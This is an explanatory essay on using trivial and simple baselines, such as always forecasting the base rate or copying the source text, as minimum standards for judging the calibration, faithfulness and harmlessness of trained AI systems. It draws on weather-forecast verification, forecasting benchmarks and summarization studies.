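# Simple baselines as minimum standards for the safety of trained AI systems

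## What a baseline floor is and how a trained system can fall below it

In machine learning, a baseline is a deliberately simple method that researchers run on the same test as a trained system to measure how much the training improved performance. In safety testing, the trained system sometimes scores lower than the baseline. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads logs of AI agents at work and labels each log safe or unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that answering "unsafe" every time earns a score of 0.690 on this benchmark. Five of the 21 real models in their comparison scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could distinguish safe logs from unsafe ones to some degree.

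A trivial baseline ignores its input or does no real work on it. Examples are labeling everything "unsafe", picking answers at random, and copying the input word for word. A simple baseline does use the input but takes little effort, such as flagging long replies, counting the words that a summary shares with its source, or asking an off-the-shelf model a plain question. A baseline's score on a safety measure is the floor for that measure, and a system below the floor does worse than the baseline. Each floor applies to a particular measure and test, so a system can be above one floor and below another.

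The safety properties at issue are calibration, faithfulness and harmlessness. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the stated things turn out true. Its trivial rule is to always forecast the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. Where it rains on 30% of days, forecasting "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A summary is faithful if it contains only what the source supports, so a verbatim copy is trivially faithful. (An explanation of a model's behaviour is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed.) Harmlessness means not producing harmful text or taking harmful actions, so a program that refuses every request is completely harmless. Nobody would want to use any of these rules, so it is informative when a trained system does worse than one of them.

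### Measuring the distance from the floor

Forecasters have a standard way to put a number on the comparison, the skill score. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from a working group of weather-forecast evaluators, gives the general form:

skill = (system − baseline) / (perfect − baseline)

The result is the fraction of the gap between the baseline's score and a perfect score that the system closes. A perfect system gets 1, a system that matches the baseline gets 0, and a system that is worse than the baseline gets a negative number. The formula also works for measures of error, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

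In a hypothetical example, a company tests a detector of harmful text on 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 50 are harmful, so the base rate is 5%. The detector catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 80 of the 950 harmless replies. It gets 910 replies right, for an accuracy of 91%. A rule that calls every reply harmless gets 950 right, or 95%. Relative to that rule, the detector's skill is (0.91 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = −0.8.

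Most people would still prefer the detector, because the rule catches no harm. The detector also scores higher on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful replies caught and the share of harmless replies let through. The detector catches 80% of harmful replies and lets through about 92% of harmless ones, so it scores 0.86. The rule lets through every harmless reply but catches no harmful ones, so it scores 0.5. Under this measure, the same detector on the same replies has a skill of about +0.7.

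AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is another measure that a constant answer cannot exploit. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the base rate. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, turn this into a skill score by doubling it and subtracting 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is not evidence of calibration. A detector that puts every probability far too high can still have a perfect AUROC.

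### Weather forecasters and one-feature rules

The practice of scoring against a do-nothing rule goes back to a dispute over tornado forecasts. In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district, and 96.6% of them were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. By the formula above, Finley's skill was about −0.86.

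Meteorologists have since settled on two usual reference forecasts. Climatology predicts the long-term average, and persistence predicts that the latest observation will continue. According to JWGFVR, either is usually a better standard than random chance. The ten daily temperature forecasts in the guide's sample miss by an average of 2.4 degrees from the second day on. Over the same days, repeating the previous day's temperature misses by 4.6 degrees, and always predicting the guide's climatological value of 14 degrees misses by 4.8. The forecasts therefore have a skill of 0.46 against persistence and 0.49 against climatology, so readers can't properly interpret a skill score without knowing its baseline.

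Machine learning had a milder version of the Finley affair a century later. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, wrote a program called 1R that picks a single feature of the data and classifies every case by that feature alone. He compared it with C4, a leading program of the day that builds decision trees from many features, on 16 datasets, most of them in common use. For each dataset, he trained both programs on two-thirds of the cases, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average. Much of that gap came from two datasets, one on chess endgames (67.6% for 1R against 99.2% for C4) and one on soybean diseases. On the other 14, the average gap was 3.1 points.

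Holte thought that most of his datasets represented a class of real problems, but he said simple rules shouldn't be expected to do well on others, such as predicting protein structure. His 1993 result about decision trees is also no evidence about language models. The principle that a complicated method must justify its complexity with extra accuracy carries over better. Holte also observed that always guessing the most common class is usually too easy to beat, and proposed the one-feature rule as a more demanding benchmark. Safety research needs simple baselines as well as trivial ones for the same reason.

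### How training can take a system below a floor

It is surprising when a trained system does worse than a rule that ignores its input, because a flexible system could in principle learn to imitate the rule. It will do so only if its training favors that behavior.

Training often rewards something other than the safety property being measured. Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers and prefer the firm ones. Training on those ratings favours confident wording, and the chatbot ends up attaching "95% sure" to answers that are right 70% of the time. A program that labelled all of those answers "70% sure" would be perfectly calibrated, so the chatbot's stated confidence is worse than the program's even though the chatbot has far more knowledge.

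Ordinary classifiers show a measurable form of this trade-off. Flores and colleagues trained two versions of XGBoost, a widely used learning program, to predict breast cancer risk, and adjusted one to a decision threshold of 2%. Doctors consider a preventive drug at risks of roughly 1.66% to 3%, and over that range the adjusted version had the lowest error of the models compared. Over the full range of thresholds it had the highest, with a Brier score (the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better) of 0.0415 against 0.0263. The adjustment may suit a clinic, but it gives a worse forecast to anyone who reads the output as a plain probability.

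Flexible systems also fit accidental patterns in their training data. Holte gives the example of a medical dataset that includes each patient's name. A rule based on the name classifies the training cases perfectly but is useless on new patients. Holte deleted a feature of this kind by hand from two of his datasets, but subtler accidental patterns remain after such cleaning. On a breast cancer dataset, the rules 1R learned scored 68.7%, below the 70.3% from always guessing the most common class. On a hepatitis dataset, they scored 76.3%, compared with 79.4% for always guessing the most common class.

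Suppose that 80% of patients survive and that a certain feature has nothing to do with survival. In a small sample, the feature may look related to death by chance, and a learned rule may then predict death for the 10% of patients who have it. On new patients, the rule is right about only 20% of that group. Always predicting survival would be right about 80% of them, so the learned rule lowers total accuracy by six percentage points. When the real signal is weak, any departure from the constant answer is more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it.

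A simple rule can also be safe because it attempts so little. AgentHarm, another benchmark in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks that take several steps. They define safety on it as one minus the average share of each task's grading criteria that the agent satisfies. An agent that does nothing therefore scores a perfect 1, while the 18 models that completed all three of the study's main benchmarks score from 0.24 to 0.89. This floor is also the highest possible score, so no system can beat it, and the skill formula breaks down because its denominator is zero. Training that makes an agent better at finishing tasks will tend to lower its score unless the agent also learns which tasks to refuse. Such a safety score can't be interpreted without also measuring how much legitimate work the agent gets done.

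### Three readings of a baseline's win

When a trivial rule beats a trained system, the system may be poor, the score may reward the wrong thing, or the test may give away the right answers through some by-product of how people built it. The first problem calls for retraining the system, the second for replacing the score, and the third for rebuilding the test. Telling them apart takes a further observation, because the result of the comparison is the same in all three cases.

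One way to test the score is to regrade the same outputs with a measure on which a constant answer earns zero. If the system now beats the constant answer, the original score is probably at fault. Finley's critics did this with his tornado forecasts. Finley had predicted 100 tornadoes and 28 of them occurred, out of 51 in all. Gilbert calculated that chance alone would have produced about two hits, removed those from the count, and got a success ratio of 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had caught (55%) and subtracted the share of quiet occasions on which he had raised a false alarm (under 3%), which gave 0.523. Predicting "no tornado" every time scores zero on both measures, so Finley's results show real skill that percentage correct had hidden.

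A developer could keep trying measures until the system beats the baseline, so the choice of measure has to follow from how much harm each kind of error does. Flores and colleagues show that using accuracy amounts to assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. For tornadoes that seems absurd today, but it did not seem so to everyone at the time. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen ended the forecasts in 1887 because he believed that predicting a tornado would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. For someone who holds that view, never predicting a tornado is better than issuing Finley's forecasts, and the fault lies with the forecasts rather than with the measure.

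One way to look for a leak is to change the test and score it the same way. Suppose a test asks which statements are true, and its writers happened to make the false ones longer. A rule that flags long statements will do well without assessing truth, but will drop to guessing if the statements are rewritten to equal length. A system that keeps its score on the new version was judging truth. If its score drops along with the rule's, it was using length too, which means that the test leaked and the system is also poor. Leaks mostly help simple baselines, though a constant answer can't use a clue in the input because it never reads the input. It can still gain from a lopsided base rate.

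A simple rule's high accuracy does not prove that there is a leak, however. Holte included two versions of a dataset on votes in the US Congress, one of them without its most informative feature. Without that feature, 1R fell from 95.2% to 86.8% and C4 from 95.6% to 89.4%, both still far above the 61.4% that comes from always guessing the larger class. The problem really is easy, since the remaining votes were also informative. Holte also looked into how people had assembled his datasets and concluded that they had probably engineered only two, chess and soybean, to be easy to learn. 1R lagged furthest behind C4 on those two. If the clue a simple rule relies on will still be there when people use the system, the rule is a legitimate shortcut, and the complicated system should find it too.

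The remaining case is a poor system, which loses to the baseline even though the score suits the purpose and the test cannot leak. For example, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a competition in which teams use machine learning to forecast the weather three and four weeks ahead. They submit their forecasts in real time, so the weather they are forecasting cannot be in their training data. Each forecast divides probability among five bands. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains that the climatology baseline gives each band 20%, so any team could have matched the floor by submitting those numbers.

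Many AI weather models did not beat the baseline, climatology. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) counts 39 models that forecast every variable for at least one full 13-week period. Five models beat climatology at both lead times in the autumn of 2025, and seven did in the following winter. These counts come from a chart that shows only the best model from each of the ten leading teams, so the full number could be somewhat higher. The most successful entry, MicroDuet, used machine learning to correct the output of ECMWF's physics-based model. ECMWF reported later in 2026 that more teams had beaten the baseline over successive rounds.

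## Calibration compared with always forecasting the base rate

Comparing a forecaster with the rule of always stating the base rate takes a score that works on probabilities, and the usual choice is the Brier score. Written out for N questions, with p for the forecast probability and y for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

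Scoring forecasts by squared error gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If an event has probability q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p equals q. The same formula gives the exact average score for forecasting p on every question when a share q of the events happen. Always forecasting the base rate therefore scores q(1 − q). At a base rate of 40%, that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the worst acceptable score for any system tested on those questions.

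### Why calibration error cannot rank forecasters

The Brier score splits into three parts once the questions are grouped by the probability the forecaster gave them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated for a group of questions and the share of those events that happened. Lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate, q, so it is higher when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is q(1 − q) and depends only on the questions. The constant forecast puts every question in one group, whose share is the base rate. Its reliability and resolution are therefore both zero, and its score equals the uncertainty.

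Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. A forecaster gives 40 of the events a 70% probability, and 36 of them happen. The other 60 get a 10% probability, and 4 of them happen. The 70% forecasts are too low and the 10% forecasts are slightly too high. Reliability is 0.017 and resolution is 0.167, so the Brier score is 0.24 + 0.017 − 0.167 = 0.09, far better than the 0.24 from always forecasting the 40% base rate.

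Many papers instead report expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The hypothetical forecaster has an ECE of 0.10 and the constant has an ECE of 0, so a ranking by ECE would put the constant first even though it uses no information about individual questions. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem when they designed *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for programs that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. If they had ranked entries only by the quality of those predictions, a language model that always fails would have won, because its failures are perfectly predictable.

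The Brier skill score applies the general skill formula with the base-rate forecast as the baseline:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty) = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

The right-hand form shows that a system falls below the floor when it loses more from miscalibrated probabilities than it gains from distinguishing more likely outcomes from less likely ones.

Raw Brier scores are hard to compare between tests because their scale depends on the base rate, as Pacchiardi and colleagues also note. If half the events happen, always forecasting the base rate scores 0.25, so a score of 0.09 is very good. If only 5% happen, always forecasting 5% scores 0.0475, so 0.09 is nearly twice as bad.

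### Five models on prediction-market questions

A striking recent claim that language models miss this floor comes from KalshiBench, a test built on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange for contracts on future events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs. About 40% resolved "yes", so the floor was 0.24. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had positive skill, at 0.057. The other four ranged from −0.41 to −0.80, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning scored lowest. Nel concluded that most of the models did worse than predicting the base rate, and that extended reasoning hurts calibration.

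The published counts don't fit that conclusion. Nel asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer is "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times, and each of those answers should have come with a number below 50, but it gave a number below 50 only once.

A second clue is in the breakdown by confidence, which has a column labeled as accuracy. For GPT-5.2, the weighted average of that column is 40.3%, exactly the share of questions that resolved "yes", while the model's answers were right 65.3% of the time. So the column records how often events happened, regardless of the model's answers. Nel reads it as showing that GPT-5.2 was right only 33.7% of the time when it was at least 90% confident. Another table in the same paper checks confidence against whether the model's answers were correct. It shows that GPT-5.2 was wrong 27.7%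 of the time when its confidence was above 90%, so it was right about 72% of the time.

GPT-5.2 most likely stated its confidence in whichever answer it had just given, while the scoring treated that number as the probability of "yes". A reply of "no" with 95% confidence would then have counted as a 95% forecast that the event would happen. The prompt makes this confusion easy. Right after the request for the probability of "yes", it includes an instruction that the model should be correct about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, which refers to confidence in its own answer.

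Nel's tables contain enough to rescore the forecasts on that reading. The calculation that follows is a check on the paper and does not appear in it. Let c be the model's confidence in its own answer. A right answer then scores (1 − c)² and a wrong one scores c², and the average over all questions works out as

Brier score = (mean of c²) + (share right) − 2 × (mean of c, counting wrong answers as 0)

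- The mean of c² is about 0.662. This comes from squaring the average confidence in each published band and weighting by the number of answers, with the single 3% counted as 97% confidence in "no".
- The share right is 0.653.
- Average confidence is 0.801. Wrong answers make up 0.347 of the total and have an average confidence of 0.769, so they contribute 0.267. That leaves 0.534 for the right ones.

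The result is 0.662 + 0.653 − 1.068 = 0.247, so GPT-5.2's skill is about −0.03 instead of −0.80. As a test of the method, reading the same numbers as the probability of "yes" gives 0.43, which matches the published 0.433.

The same problem seems to affect three of the other models. In the table, the last column applies the correction to all five.

| Model | Share right | Published Brier score | Published skill | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Rescored Brier score |
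|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.227 | 0.057 | 191 | 177 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.339 | −0.407 | 204 | 42 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.347 | −0.446 | 211 | 70 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.433 | −0.799 | 231 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.346 | −0.437 | 228 | 117 | 0.26 |

The only model with positive published skill is also the only one whose numbers mostly match its answers. After rescoring, all five models score within about 0.02 of the base-rate floor, above or below. With 300 questions, gaps that small could easily be due to chance. The published confidence bands omit up to eight answers per model, too few to change that conclusion.

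The rescoring assumes that each model put more than half of its probability on the answer it chose. Checking the individual replies would settle whether this is true. The low scores were arguably deserved, because the prompt asked for the probability of "yes" and a user who took the number at face value would have been badly misled. But this real failure was one of following a format, and the remedy is a clearer prompt or a check that the number agrees with the answer. It does not support Nel's suggestion that long chains of reasoning make a model overconfident.

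Part of Nel's finding still holds. GPT-5.2's average confidence was about 80%, but it was right 65% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 15 percentage points. That was roughly enough to cancel the benefit of its information about the questions. As of the end of January 2026, Nel had posted only the original version of the paper, dated 17 December 2025.

### Forecasting whether cancer trials finish

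A later study has a clearer example of a model doing worse than the base-rate forecast. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four models for the probability that a Phase 3 cancer trial would run to completion instead of stopping early, using 675 trials that started after 2015. Always forecasting the base rate scored 0.193, and lower scores are better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse, at 0.223, while Claude Opus 5.5 (0.101), GPT-5.5 (0.129) and Gemini 3.6 Flash (0.130) did better.

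DeepSeek's forecasts did contain some information about the trials. Their AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.716 for a conventional decision-tree model, but the decision-tree model had a much better Brier score of 0.159. DeepSeek's Brier score was worse because it answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and a wrong answer at either extreme receives the maximum penalty of 1 point. In the terms of the decomposition, its poor reliability cancelled out the benefit of its resolution. Fezzi then applied Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction explained below, and DeepSeek's Brier score improved to 0.148.

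The figure of 0.193 is the score for Fezzi's constant forecast of 84.2%, the completion rate among older trials that started by 2015. Only 75.4% of the test trials were completed, so a constant forecast at that rate would score 0.754 × 0.246 = 0.185, and Fezzi's scores (0.842 − 0.754)² + 0.185 = 0.193. The older rate is arguably the fairer baseline for a raw forecast, since nobody can know the base rate of future events. KalshiBench used the rate among its own test questions, which makes its baseline slightly stricter. For the corrected forecasts, 0.185 is the better comparison, because Fezzi fitted each correction on half of the test trials and applied it to the other half, so the correction could reflect the newer completion rate. Measured against 0.185, correction raises DeepSeek's skill from about −0.20 to about +0.20.

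The three successes are probably less impressive than they look. Given only a trial's design, with its title and registry number removed, the models returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of trials, so they had evidently seen many of these trials in training. The trial records also leaked the outcome, because the registry shows how many patients had enrolled when a trial stopped early. When Fezzi withheld enrollment, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still beat the constant, at 0.113, 0.142 and 0.150. The decision tree scored 0.197, just below the floor, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from the leak. On 136 trials that reached a final status after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, the four models' AUROCs dropped to between 0.57 and 0.72.

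Even the strongest model can lose to the constant if the base rate is lopsided enough. Fezzi rescored the same forecasts after dropping every stopped trial except those that stopped because the drug was not working. In the remaining sample, 94.1% of trials were completed and the constant had a Brier score of 0.057. Claude ranked these trials as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.931, but its Brier score was 0.089. None of the four models beat the constant before Platt scaling, but all four did afterward, with scores of 0.041 to 0.055. This test is somewhat unfair to the raw forecasts, because they gave the probability of stopping for any reason and most of the stopped trials were then dropped. It still shows that a small amount of miscalibration can make a system score worse than the constant when the event is nearly certain.

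### Recalibration as a second floor

If a correction with one or two parameters can fix a system's probabilities, as it did for DeepSeek, a new, resource-intensive method for improving calibration should beat the corrected system as well as the raw one.

Three corrections are common. Each uses forecasts with known outcomes to fit a rule for adjusting the stated probability, then applies that rule to new forecasts.

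*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) proposed temperature scaling for neural networks. The method has one parameter, T, and divides the network's raw scores by it before converting them to probabilities. With two possible outcomes, this divides the log-odds by T. A forecast of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, so T = 2 reduces the log-odds to 1.47, which is a forecast of about 81%. A T above 1 moves forecasts toward 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. A forecast of 50% never changes, so temperature scaling cannot correct a system that is consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

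Platt scaling adds a second parameter that shifts every forecast up or down. In Fezzi's version, the new log-odds are A times the old log-odds plus B. If A is 0, every question gets the same forecast, so always forecasting the base rate is a special case of Platt scaling. If a system's raw forecasts contain no information, Platt scaling turns them all into the base rate, provided that the fitting data resemble the test data.

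Isotonic regression uses no formula. Instead, it fits a step function that never falls as the stated probability rises, choosing the steps that minimize the squared error. It can fix distortions of almost any shape, but it needs more data. None of the three methods can do much to improve a system's ranking of the questions, because none reverses the order of two forecasts when the original order was informative, except in the unusual case of a Platt fit with negative A.

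Temperature scaling fits only one parameter, which is sometimes too few to correct a model's calibration. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) had four small open-weight models sort reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The raw Brier scores ranged from 0.128 to 0.374. Temperature scaling improved them by less than 0.001 on average, while isotonic regression reduced them by 27.7% in Cameroon and 17.2% in Nigeria.

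The fitted staircases show why. For Llama 3.2 on the Cameroon reports, the correction mapped every stated confidence below 80% to 15%. For Mistral 7B on the Nigeria reports, the corrected probability stayed at zero until the stated confidence passed 75%. Temperature scaling divides by a single number, which stretches or squeezes the whole scale smoothly and cannot produce a long flat stretch followed by a jump. A researcher who had tried only that method might have wrongly concluded that no simple correction could fix the miscalibration. The percentage improvements are measured against the raw outputs, so they do not show how the models compare with a base rate.

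*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from seven models on 1,614 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, all resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. According to an appendix, 83% of the events resolved "No". Always forecasting a 17% chance of "Yes" would therefore give a Brier score of 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141, a figure the paper does not calculate. Lower scores are better, and all seven models' raw forecasts scored worse than this, from 0.146 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.185 for Qwen3-8B. The raw forecasts were also less accurate, at 75% to 80%, than answering "No" every time, which would be correct for 83% of the questions.

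Platt scaling brought Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.129, clearly better than the floor. The other six models scored between 0.138 and 0.151, roughly at the floor or a little worse. Platt scaling includes the base-rate forecast as a special case, but it can still score worse than that forecast, probably because Dai and colleagues fitted the correction on questions that resolved a few months earlier, and the mix of questions had changed.

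A bigger change in the questions does more damage to calibration. Applying the same corrections to 3,208 Kalshi questions made calibration worse with both Platt scaling and isotonic regression. For Qwen3-32B, the expected calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.148 with Platt scaling and to 0.141 with isotonic regression. A recalibrated system has therefore been shown to be calibrated only on questions like those used to fit the correction, and an evaluator should fit the correction on one source of questions and test it on another before relying on it.

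Dai and colleagues' own method is a small language model that reads the question and the original forecast, then outputs an adjusted forecast. They trained it on outcomes and on the spread of human forecasts. On the main test it scored between 0.125 and 0.137 across the seven models, better than the base rate in every case. It beat the raw forecasts by much more than it beat isotonic regression, where the margin was only 0.004 for Claude Sonnet 4 and for Qwen3-32B. On the Kalshi questions its margin over isotonic regression was wider, 0.228 against 0.244 for Qwen3-32B, so the strongest argument for the more elaborate method is that it performs better on unfamiliar questions.

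### Calibration before and after post-training

A language model first learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, often with rewards based on human ratings. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the classic evidence that post-training can harm calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the probabilities that the pre-trained model assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were correct, but they matched much less well after post-training.

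Later work has looked for the cause. Fezzi cites 2025 research that attributes it to reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, because they favor confident responses. Fezzi also cites a 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that separates the effect of training a model to follow instructions from that of the chat template, the fixed formatting placed around a conversation. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the GPT-4 comparison on today's strongest models, because developers do not usually release the pre-trained versions.

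Measured calibration also depends on how a researcher extracts the probability. Dai and colleagues compared the probabilities a model states with the ones it assigns internally to the words "Yes" and "No". For Llama 3.3 70B, the stated forecasts had a calibration error of 0.119 and the internal ones 0.265. The model wrote out a rationale before answering, and Dai and colleagues suggest that this pushed the internal probabilities toward 0 or 1. An evaluator who used only the internal probabilities would have greatly overestimated the calibration error of the forecasts users see.

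Post-training can also improve calibration if it rewards a model for stating probabilities close to the outcome. Dai and colleagues tested two models that other groups had trained further in this way on forecasting questions. Calibration error fell from 0.111 for Qwen3-32B to 0.046 for Future-as-a-label-32B, which was built on it, and the Brier score fell from 0.158 to 0.137. For OpenForecaster-8B, built on Qwen3-8B, calibration error fell from 0.164 to 0.084 and the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.157.

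These are large gains over the raw models, but recalibrating the raw models achieves most of the same improvement with almost no effort. Isotonic regression on the untouched Qwen3-32B also gives 0.137. On the untouched Qwen3-8B, isotonic regression gives 0.141 and Platt scaling gives 0.151, both better than OpenForecaster-8B. The comparison slightly disadvantages the specialized models, because the corrections were fitted to questions from the same two platforms as the test. Both specialized models also rank the questions better than the originals do, which recalibration cannot achieve. Results on the Kalshi questions were split. OpenForecaster-8B scored 0.244 and beat both corrected versions of its base model, while Future-as-a-label-32B scored 0.258, worse than its uncorrected base model.

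### Current systems against naive forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the largest ongoing comparison. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the rest are generated automatically from databases of stock prices and similar data. Its Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes 100% as perfect and 50% as an uninformed guess.

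On the market questions, entrants see a market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Copying that price is a stronger trivial baseline than forecasting the base rate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post that uses the benchmark's official data, calculates that copying would have earned an index of 70.9 as of August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below that.

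ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the market price in the prompt. Without it, they scored 51.5, barely above the 50 for answering "50%" every time. An index of 51.5 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.235. Always forecasting the base rate would match that score if about 38% of the questions resolved "yes", and beat it if fewer did, so these models may well do worse than that forecast too. With the price, they scored 68.1, which is still worse than repeating the price. These models lack the search tools and other aids that outside teams can use, so their scores understate what current systems can do.

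The best systems score well above both baselines. Cassi, which breaks each question into parts, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts, had an index of 76.6. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, had 75.6. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) lists systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It also warns that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation because the human forecasts date from 2024.

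Matching superforecasters is not quite enough to show that a system beats the market price. Dominus tested 527 entries against the price question by question. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecaster median were both significantly better. Dominus argues that the uncorrected result is fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable, but chance alone would also have put about two entries ahead.

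A separate contest on Metaculus supports the same conclusion. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professional forecasters, a difference far from statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

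## Faithful summaries compared with copying the source

Copying sentences from the source is a simple baseline for summaries, as always forecasting the base rate is for predictions. For news, the usual rule is to copy the first three sentences, since reporters put the main facts first. Copied sentences can still mislead when they lose their context. "She denied it" is unclear without the sentence that identifies "she", and the article may correct an early claim further down. But copying adds no new claims, whereas a system that rephrases can misinterpret what a sentence means or how the sentences fit together.

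Here is an invented news item with three summaries:

- Source: "Marlow's council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge for repairs. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports last month. The work will cost $2 million. One council member said she hoped the bridge would reopen by spring. The council has not set a date."
- Copied: "Marlow's council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street bridge for repairs. Engineers found cracks in two of its supports last month. The work will cost $2 million."
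- Rephrased, unfaithful: "The cracked Elm Street bridge will close for $2 million of repairs and reopen by spring."
- Rephrased, faithful: "The cracked Elm Street bridge will close for $2 million of repairs, with no reopening date."

The unfaithful summary is about half as long as the copied one and reads better, but it presents one council member's hope as a plan.

Researchers commonly measure copying in two ways. Coverage is the percentage of a summary's words that also appear in the source. Density is the length of the copied span that a word belongs to, averaged over all the words in the summary:

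density = Σ (length of each copied span)² / number of words in the summary

The copied summary is a single 29-word span from the source, so its coverage is 100% and its density is 29. The unfaithful rephrasing has a coverage of 88% and a density of 1.75, and the faithful one has 75% and 1.25. Both measures correctly rank the copied summary first, but they wrongly rank the unfaithful rephrasing above the faithful one because its false claim ("reopen by spring") comes word for word from the source.

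### Separating faithfulness from copying

By 2021 several groups had published training methods meant to make summaries more faithful. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, asked whether these methods made systems better at rephrasing or just made them copy more. Their test has four steps:

1. Calculate the coverage of every human-written summary in the training data, and sort the examples into four groups of roughly equal size, from least copying to most.
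2. Train a separate control model on each group, using the same starting model (BART, with 406 million parameters) and no technique for improving faithfulness.
3. Have each control summarize the same 200 articles, and ask three people per summary whether the article supports it. The faithfulness score is the share of "yes" answers.
4. Plot the four controls by coverage and faithfulness, and join the points. A new method improves what the paper calls effective faithfulness only if it lands above this curve at its own level of coverage.

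One of their two datasets was Gigaword, where the task is to write a news article's headline from its first sentence. The last column below is a straight-line calculation from the published scores and is not in the paper.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Points above or below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (least copying) | 50.3% | 71.8% | 0 |
| Control 2 | 60.6% | 79.5% | 0 |
| Control 3 | 73.6% | 86.7% | 0 |
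| Control 4 (most copying) | 86.9% | 89.2% | 0 |
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | −3.8 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | −0.6 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | +2.5 |

The two published methods are DAE training and Loss Truncation. DAE training uses an automatic checker to find unsupported words in the human-written summaries and leaves those words out of the training. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts least well. Both methods beat ordinary BART, the usual comparison in a paper, by three to four points, but both fall below the curve.

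The straight line between two controls is a fair standard because anyone could reach any point on it by mixing them. Using Control 4 for a random 35% of articles and Control 3 for the rest would match the coverage of DAE training and score about 87.5%, compared with 86.3% for DAE training. Control 3 alone was slightly more faithful than DAE training and copied less.

The Gigaword scores don't support Ladhak and colleagues' conclusion that the methods' gains came mostly from extra copying. Loss Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points over ordinary BART. An increase of that size along the curve corresponds to only about 0.6 points of faithfulness, but Loss Truncation gained 3.8. Ordinary BART's poor performance is more surprising. Training on a quarter of the data, picked for a consistent level of copying, helped about as much as either published method, so the controls were a much stronger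 baseline than ordinary BART.

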